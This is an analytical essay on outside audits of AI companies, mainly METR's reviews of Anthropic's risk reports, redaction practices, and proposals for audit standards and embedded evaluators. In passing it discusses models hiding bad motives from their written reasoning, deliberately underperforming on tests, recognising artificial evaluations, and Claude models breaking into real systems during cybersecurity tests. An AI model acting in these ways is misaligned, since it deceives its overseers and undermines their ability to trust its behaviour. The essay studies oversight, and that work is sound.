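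Anthropic started these reviews voluntarily. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the first report as practice for duties the company might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with power over the company's board, may request an outside review but had not done so for the August 2026 report. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These commitments have some value, but a company can usually change safety rules it wrote itself.

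### The full draft and a list of assumptions

The first report covered "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This is the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access METR received. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the risk report, with the planned redactions marked. The team also read a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research,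 which had tested an early version of Opus 4. That permission was valuable because secrecy agreements can otherwise stop two auditors of the same model from discussing their findings.

Near the start, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. The list had ten assumptions, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, even in earlier stages of training. A third was that Anthropic had not held back anything that researchers would consider essential.

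METR published the ten assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers learned that Anthropic had filled in the form but not which assumptions it had confirmed. For GPT-5, readers had at least received a summary of what OpenAI said.

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers in two ways. It asked the company to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and to contact them privately. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs roughly matched the company's answers.

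One interview is very little evidence about a company with thousands of employees. The prospect of an interview may still have improved the answers on the form, since people answer more carefully if they expect a colleague to be asked the same questions.

### The answer Anthropic had to correct

One of the ten assumptions was about the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. As with GPT-5, this reasoning is poor evidence of a model's motives if training has pushed the model to leave out its bad intentions.

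Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information on the subject in the safety document for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

There is no sign that the first answer was a lie, and people at the company may have believed it. People can answer a broad question from memory but have to check when asked for details. An interview might not have caught the mistake, because an employee with the same belief would have confirmed the answer.

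The correction was also relevant to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory have bad motives that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that this was more plausible if training had discouraged the model from writing them down. To explain this, METR disclosed the substance of one secret answer, which was that training had involved some pressure of this kind. METR still thought hidden motives were unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

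Anthropic fixed many other problems while METR was drafting its review. METR called an issue "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the risk report's main conclusion, and "significant" if it added real uncertainty about a claim without affecting that conclusion. An earlier version of the review included 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version included 9 and 3. Some of the published issues were new, so METR had removed more than 11 of the earlier ones. It gave the totals but did not list the issues it had removed.

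### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned to remove from its own report. METR assessed them by four tests, which it used again in March 2026 for the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | What METR asks | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material is missing, and how much? | Fairly small passages, all marked, on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
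| Justification | Are the company's public reasons sound? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets | Mostly, but METR would have worded one reason differently |
| Balance | Is the trade-off between the company's interests and the public's reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the missing passages bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Two kinds were material to METR's assessment | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

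A reviewer bound by a non-disclosure agreement is well placed to test whether redactions are justified. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment, but the reviewer can read the passage and say which it is without revealing the text. In METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, four of the five redactions were labelled "intellectual property protection". METR accepted the label, but pointed out that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons". METR thought it should have added "operational security", since the passage also concerned the company's own protection. These corrections are small, but they suggest that METR compared each label with the redacted text.

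The balance test requires more judgement. METR has to weigh the public's interest in a fact it can't describe publicly, while it depends on the company for future access. Its verdict may well be right, but readers have little way to check it.

The most informative case on materiality is from October 2025, when METR said that two kinds of redacted information had affected its assessment. One was Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended a public summary, and Anthropic added a statement that it had shared such an estimate and some details with METR. Readers learn from it what kind of evidence exists but not what the evidence shows, which is much less than the gist a British suspect must receive. METR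 also said that it could not directly verify the estimates.

A larger gap is that the four tests apply only to passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed. In March, Anthropic also sent METR private messages containing information it had never put in the report, and METR did not review whether each omission was appropriate. A company could therefore do well on all four tests by leaving information out of its report from the start.

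### A veto and one reworded passage

METR disclosed that Anthropic had a contractual right to veto the whole review of the Opus 4.6 report, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. Anthropic could also redact sensitive information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. METR said it aimed to limit future publication review to redactions, with no general veto.

Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the publication review changed one passage. METR's description of a minor issue revealed too much about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so METR reworded it. The published version still says that these changes may have been large enough that good behaviour by Opus 4.5 gives no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR added that none of its major conclusions depended on the details it had removed.

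Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This considerably weakens a veto, because if METR announces a review in February and has published nothing by July, journalists can ask why. For this to work, an auditor has to announce each review before it knows what it will find. If it announced only the reviews that were going well, nobody would notice when it published nothing about the others.

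The review that Anthropic allowed METR to publish was fairly critical. METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise artificial tests, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. The review also revealed that Anthropic had privately told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. Learning this made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in the other experiments.

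METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could observe that, so part of METR's confidence didn't depend on non-public information.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In May 2026 METR published a harsher review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger that AI could automate research and development, including AI research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate this work, so the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that the report did not adequately support it.

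Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's standard tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have ticked "unlikely". Anthropic could then have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40 per cent chance is far above "very low".

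METR found other weaknesses in the survey. Anthropic told employees in the opening line that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also sought clarification only from the five employees whose first answers implied more risk. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to think that this had happened, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

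The survey's question about full automation was also too narrow, if not the wrong one to ask. If AI did all the coding and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without being fully automated.

Anthropic then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the crucial question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic's report nevertheless stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It would have been accurate to say that 15 put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and that one didn't answer.

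According to METR, Anthropic privately shared benchmark results, an analysis of how its staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough to show that it was very low. For that, METR also needed evidence from outside the company, which came from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more and would probably have rated some issues "critical", meaning severe enough for it to reject the main conclusion.

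So the public can follow much of the reasoning behind METR's favourable conclusion. METR's access was more useful for its criticism, because it learned of the survey's wording and the missing answer from what Anthropic showed it. But for a model that Anthropic kept in-house, METR would have had to rely on its own tests and the company's evidence.

Anthropic had a veto over this review too, and it made no redactions. That is better evidence of Anthropic's good faith than its approval of the October 2025 review, because the finding that Anthropic had not made its case was more embarrassing. The finding also strengthens the case for trusting METR, which reached it while Anthropic could still have blocked the review.

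### Corrected before the public saw it

METR wrote two versions of the May review. In the original, it described the miscounted answer as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, it wrote that it had no issues with the presentation, because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey. METR had not yet seen the corrected report. It stated this assumption in a footnote and promised another update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

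METR published both the original and the updated version, listed the differences in an appendix to the updated one, and recommended the original. If it had published only the updated version without the appendix, readers would not have known about the miscount. It had done the same in March, when it recommended its review of the report as Anthropic had first sent it. In comparing the two March versions, METR reprinted two significant and six minor issues that it had removed because Anthropic had revised its report, along with one that it had already downgraded after a private explanation.

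Revising a risk report in private gives the public a more accurate report, and the company may act on what it learns. METR's question about training pressure led Anthropic to correct a mistake that outsiders could hardly have found. Sometimes preparing evidence for a reviewer is enough to uncover a problem. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of Claude models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

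But the removed criticisms were also evidence about Anthropic. If a tutor points out 23 mistakes in a student's essay and the final version has 12, the final version is the better guide to the subject, but we need the first draft to find out how carefully the student works alone. An AI company makes most of its safety decisions without an outside reviewer, so the public has good reason to want to know what its work looks like before anyone corrects it.

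Readers can judge the changes Anthropic makes to its report in response to METR's criticism. But if Anthropic resolves a criticism by giving METR confidential information, readers see neither the criticism nor the answer unless METR discloses the exchange. In March METR marked such cases "issue resolved by private correspondence". For example, it had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic privately explained the cause, and METR dropped the objection. Readers can see that METR raised the question and was satisfied with the answer, but not what the answer was.

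Publishing both versions of a review shows most of what private revision would hide, without revealing extra secrets. Anthropic accepted this twice while it held a veto, so it can't harm the company much. The October 2025 review would have been more informative with a similar list. However, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft on 14 April, before the "original" version of the May review, which dates from 27 April. If Anthropic persuaded METR to drop an objection during that month, the objection may appear in neither version.

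### August 2026: more access and more redaction

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, covering the models it had on 15 July. METR reviewed two sections of the report under quite different conditions.

The October review covered the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so readers can tell that it was not an inspection. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but changed no conclusions during publication review.

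Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It argued that some evidence is useful to criminals or commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and give the public their reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication.

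By then METR was already doing a deeper study, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

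METR published two documents on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

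METR's access let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out material uncertainty about it.

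The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

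Readers can still examine part of the case. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR's main estimate was that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. This evidence alone is consistent with either a modest or a dramatic speed-up. METR's confidence that the true figure was around two came partly from evidence it could not show.

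Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it had a better case than the one it could make in public. He may be right about the overall direction. But METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. It didn't report that any of this evidence was decisive.

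Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged in a post quoted by Brinsa that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Avoiding such acceleration is a better reason than ordinary trade secrecy, because people who fear rapid AI progress have their own reasons not to share these details. Unfortunately, it also applies to most of the good evidence on how AI speeds up research, because the more clearly a document shows this, the more a competitor would learn from it.

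Anthropic could have blocked the whole review in May, but it removed nothing. In November METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, so readers had to take more on trust and METR's independence mattered more.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was not independent enough. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts free use of the models, which is worth money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Most importantly, Anthropic can end the access at any time. But Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as an attempt to sabotage oversight. The May review is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic controls METR, as is a test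 in March 2026, in which a METR employee spent three weeks probing Anthropic's internal monitoring and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

But the objection about access remains. METR has often criticised Anthropic's arguments, yet it agreed that the risk was low in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. We can't learn from those reviews what Anthropic would do if METR rejected its verdict, or whether METR would find such a review harder to write.

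Even a more independent auditor than METR would lack an agreed standard to apply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. She writes that the science of these risks is young and that companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. In an established field, an auditor can apply a known standard to secret accounts, and readers know roughly what a pass means. Researchers studying AI risk are still arguing about what the standard should be, and they need the evidence to settle it. METR conceded in November that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

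## Proposals for audits with deep access

METR negotiates the terms of each review with the company under review, and the company can ask for different terms next time. Since late 2025, several groups have proposed standard terms under which auditors would see far more than most testers see now. The proposals differ on who should read the full report, who should get a summary and who should decide what to cut.

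Deeper access becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this ability undermines assessments like those required by the European Union's AI Act. An auditor who can only send a model questions may see only how it behaves when tested.

### What each assurance level lets an auditor conclude

The most detailed design is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues. It appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit co-founded by Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that the institute aims to make outside audits of the most advanced AI "effective and universal".

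Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company that made it. They call this an abstraction error. For example, a company may guard its public chatbot carefully while its staff use a riskier model internally. It may loosen a filter the week after the test. It may protect its customers' accounts well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

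Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how thoroughly the auditor checked.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, plus some private documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
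| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, full safety documents, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, training data, continuous monitoring, any decision | The company disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
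| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware, premises inspected without warning | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are very loose estimates. The levels differ mainly in how honest the reader must assume the company to be. At level 1, the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements. At level 2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. Only level 4 should satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. An auditor can publish all this without revealing any secrets.

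Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced AI and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes level 1 as similar to existing outside tests. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. METR's longer study inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 had some features of level 2, such as months of work and interviews with staff. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, with enough investment.

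### Who would read the full report

Under this design, auditors would sign non-disclosure agreements and work on monitored laptops or on the company's premises. The company could also use a "clean team", as companies do in mergers, whose members see the secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. The auditor should also be able to keep its tests secret from the company, so that the company cannot train its model on the questions.

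The paper proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. This is one of its best ideas, because under most current arrangements a company loses little by refusing. Companies would be more reluctant to refuse if it counted against them in the published conclusion.

The full report would go to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. A lightly redacted version could go to other employees and government bodies. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company and the auditor disagreed about redactions, an arbitrator, or eventually a body that sets auditing standards, would decide.

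Arbitration would be a large improvement on a contract that lets the company decide. But Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the company could publish the summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. This is a weakness, because an auditor who would have written something much harsher may still feel unable to call a mild summary unfair.

### One finding, from discovery to public summary

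Suppose a company uses 40 AI systems in-house and undergoes a level 2 audit. One of the systems is a programming agent that can read every employee's files. For eleven weeks its monitoring was switched off, although someone had ticked "monitoring active" on the release form.

The auditor has time to examine eight systems. If she picks them at random, she has a 20 per cent chance of including the agent. If the company suggests which eight to examine, her chance may be close to zero. A level 1 audit of the public chatbot would have missed the agent. So the problem is most likely to go unreported because the auditor never examines the agent.

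This auditor is lucky. She compares the form with the logs and writes, "For eleven weeks the company ran a powerful agent without monitoring, and recorded that monitoring was active."

The company then checks her draft for mistakes. It shows that the agent was turned off for two of the eleven weeks, so she changes the figure to nine. It also argues that the agent was a research prototype and therefore outside the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they learn more, but she can do that only if her contract allows it. Otherwise, the finding may be left out of her report for a reason that sounds legitimate.

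Meanwhile the company switches the monitoring on, as the design allows, and the auditor may feel some pressure to leave a problem that no longer exists out of its report.

She keeps the finding, and the board reads it in full. The company then drafts the public summary: "The auditor identified a period of incomplete monitoring in one internal tool, which has since been addressed." This is true, but it leaves out the false tick, which was the worst part because it casts doubt on every other form the company has filled in.

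The auditor can refuse to call the summary fair, but she may want next year's contract, and the company may offer to add "and documentation" after "monitoring". If she still refuses, the dispute could go to the arbitrator, where the company can argue that it has redacted nothing and only summarised. If the arbitrator accepts that argument, the false tick stays out of the summary.

The company might also publish no summary. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker of each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, which would partly address this. Readers could notice a missing conclusion if they knew when to expect one.

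Letting the auditor write the conclusions in the public summary is an easy way to remedy most of these losses after the discovery. Her sentence about the false tick contains no trade secret and wouldn't help an attacker once the monitoring was back on.

### AEF-1: what a published evaluation must disclose

AEF-1 is a standard for individual evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI, the research organisation RAND and five other groups founded in December 2025. METR's staff contributed to the standard, which METR describes as covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and Brundage and colleagues describe several requirements that affect what the public eventually reads:

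- **Presentation.** The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. This is hard to reconcile with a company's right to change the wording or tone.
- **Limits.** The evaluation discloses who did it, what it covered, what limits there were on access and what constraints applied to publication.
- **Money.** Payment does not depend on the results, and the evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
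- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally can study its internals, with enough time and computing power to do so properly. Without this, "we found nothing" may be an honest sentence that tells readers almost nothing.

The clause on money addresses problems like the one with FrontierMath, where a contract kept OpenAI's funding hidden. The clause on limits lets readers judge how much to discount a report, as they could when METR disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

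But if a company vetoes an evaluation, there is no report in which to disclose the veto. AEF-1 therefore helps people judge the evaluations they can read, but not find out how many others exist. To make that number public, evaluators would have to announce each review in advance, as Anthropic allowed METR to do for its March 2026 review.

### Describing access and making it safe

The EU's code of practice for AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. In January 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill the gap. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model, level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

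These access levels describe what the auditor receives, while the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues measure how far readers can rely on the conclusions. An auditor with complete access for only three days may not be able to conclude much, so a report needs to give the number of working days as well as the access level. Companies also have a reason to grant deeper access, since an auditor who sees too little may overestimate a danger as well as overlook one.

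The usual objection to deep access is that it leads to more leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make this objection more precise in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in its conclusions, supported the project.

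Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven risks. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it, get past its safeguards, expose secrets by accident, steal an auditor's login or keep access after the work has ended. In a matrix, they rate how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from asking the model questions to using the company's computing infrastructure. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls and say whether the company, the auditor or both should be responsible.

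This could be quite useful in negotiations, because a company that says "too risky" would have to say which risk it means. If it fears that auditors will keep their access too long, it can make their accounts expire instead of withholding the logs, and if it fears a stolen login, it can require the auditor to work on its premises.

The seven risks do not include the possibility that a true finding is never disclosed. That omission is natural in a framework about security, but it means a company could adopt the whole framework, give auditors excellent access and still veto their report.

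### Auditors who work inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) deals with publication more directly. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, usually on the premises, with access like that of employees who do similar risk assessments. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. A company could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason.

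The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, including their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not carried out. The company would read the report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material. The company would make a senior employee responsible for its response, and publish a plan showing which recommendations it would adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government.

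The auditor could report the false tick much better under this proposal. She would publish her own sentence about it, and the company could probably remove the agent's name but not the fact that someone had filled in the form wrongly. If the company tried to remove that too, she could say that it had made a material redaction.

If the company alone decides what counts as "sensitive", it can redact broadly even when its right to redact is narrowly written. In November 2026, Anthropic had no veto over METR's study but still removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The arbitrator proposed by Brundage and colleagues would be valuable here, and the two designs would work better together than either would alone.

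Companies have tried parts of this. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in July and August. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that investigators on the OpenAI visit could not question the model involved, and had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, though only Anthropic's commitment was to an ongoing arrangement. The chief executives of xAI and Microsoft have signalled general support.

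Working on site makes deliberate theft harder, because the company can control which devices auditors use and what they take home. But an auditor on site may see or overhear secrets unrelated to her work. The proposed safeguards are supervision, separate work areas and a waiting period before she can take certain other jobs. However, separate work areas also make her less likely to come across something nobody thought to show her, which is one reason to have her on site.

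### Who pays the auditor, and who checks her work

Financial auditing shows the risk of auditors depending on their clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was both auditor and consultant to the energy company Enron, earning about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the consulting. Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and would stop auditing firms from relying too heavily on any one client. Other fields often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Such a cap may be impractical for AI because there are so few leading companies, and they suggest that AI might need a higher one. They would prefer someone other than the audited company to pay, perhaps an insurer or a fund run by a regulator, and would require this at level 3. They wanted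 progress on this by the end of 2026.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. But the Forum is the companies' own association. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. This distinction is helpful here because the companies can supply the money without much harm, as long as they have no say in which auditors receive it.

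AVERI also has backers with a stake in its work. The Decoder reported at AVERI's launch that the organization had raised $7.5 million, including money from the AI Underwriting Company and from employees of leading AI companies. An insurer of AI risks would benefit from more audits, though it would presumably want them to be accurate.

Even if someone else paid auditors, they would still depend on the company for access, which is the larger problem. METR takes no payment for its evaluations of OpenAI's models but still needs the company's permission for access. Adan and colleagues found similar dependence among twelve African projects to evaluate AI. Some teams designed their own tests but relied on other organisations for computers, data, funding or models, and those teams were at most partly independent. In much the same way, an embedded auditor may choose her own tests, but she runs them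 on the company's machines and enters the building with the company's pass. An adverse inference gives the company more reason to let her in, but only a legal duty could take the choice away from the company.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse. The AI body would be a private nonprofit whose standards needed government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw accreditation from the worst. To prevent capture, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have a say in appointments.

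Oversight may be the most important part of the design for readers who can't see the evidence. The overseer of AI audits is still only a proposal, but it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and at level 3 it would receive the unredacted report. If the public summary had turned a false record into "incomplete monitoring", someone outside the company and the auditing firm could notice. The accounting board's history gives reason to expect only modest benefits, though, since its inspections have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail.

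### Too few auditors and too much reassurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. The proposed solution is to let experts who own shares do limited technical work under an independent lead auditor, to train academics and to accredit people in stages. This could make many more level 1 audits possible fairly soon, but it is less convincing for level 3, which needs several teams that can stay for years.

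Small auditors also risk being sued if an honest report causes a company's share price to fall, and the cost of a legal defense could ruin a nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. Without it, an auditor may soften accurate findings even before the company reads the draft.

Approval may also reassure people more than it should. In finance, much of the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its assurance level and its limits, and that a certification be downgraded automatically when the system changes enough to invalidate it.

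That helps, but readers could mistake the levels for safety ratings. They measure how thoroughly the auditor looked, so a company could truthfully advertise a level 3 audit that had found its safeguards hopeless. The term "limited assurance" could also mislead. Huawei's overseers used it as a warning in 2018, but here it describes an ordinary first audit, even one that finds nothing wrong. Companies that advertise the level should have to print the auditor's conclusion next to it.

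## Reporting to a regulator what the public may not hear

Under the private arrangements described so far, an auditor reports to the company and to the public, and the company usually has a say in what the public hears. A law can also let her report to an official who may see everything. Judge Warren was in that position in the *Progressive* case, where he read all the secret evidence before he ruled. A regulator who knows the full facts can stop something dangerous without explaining the details to anyone. A company may also hesitate to publish a misleading summary if it has sent the original report to the government.

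### Europe: the AI Office reads the full version

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory must do about safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

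For each model it puts on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report gives the signatory's test results and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and may contain only the redactions that national security law requires. It is due by the time the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore learn of a danger only when customers already have the model. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, there may be no Model Report.

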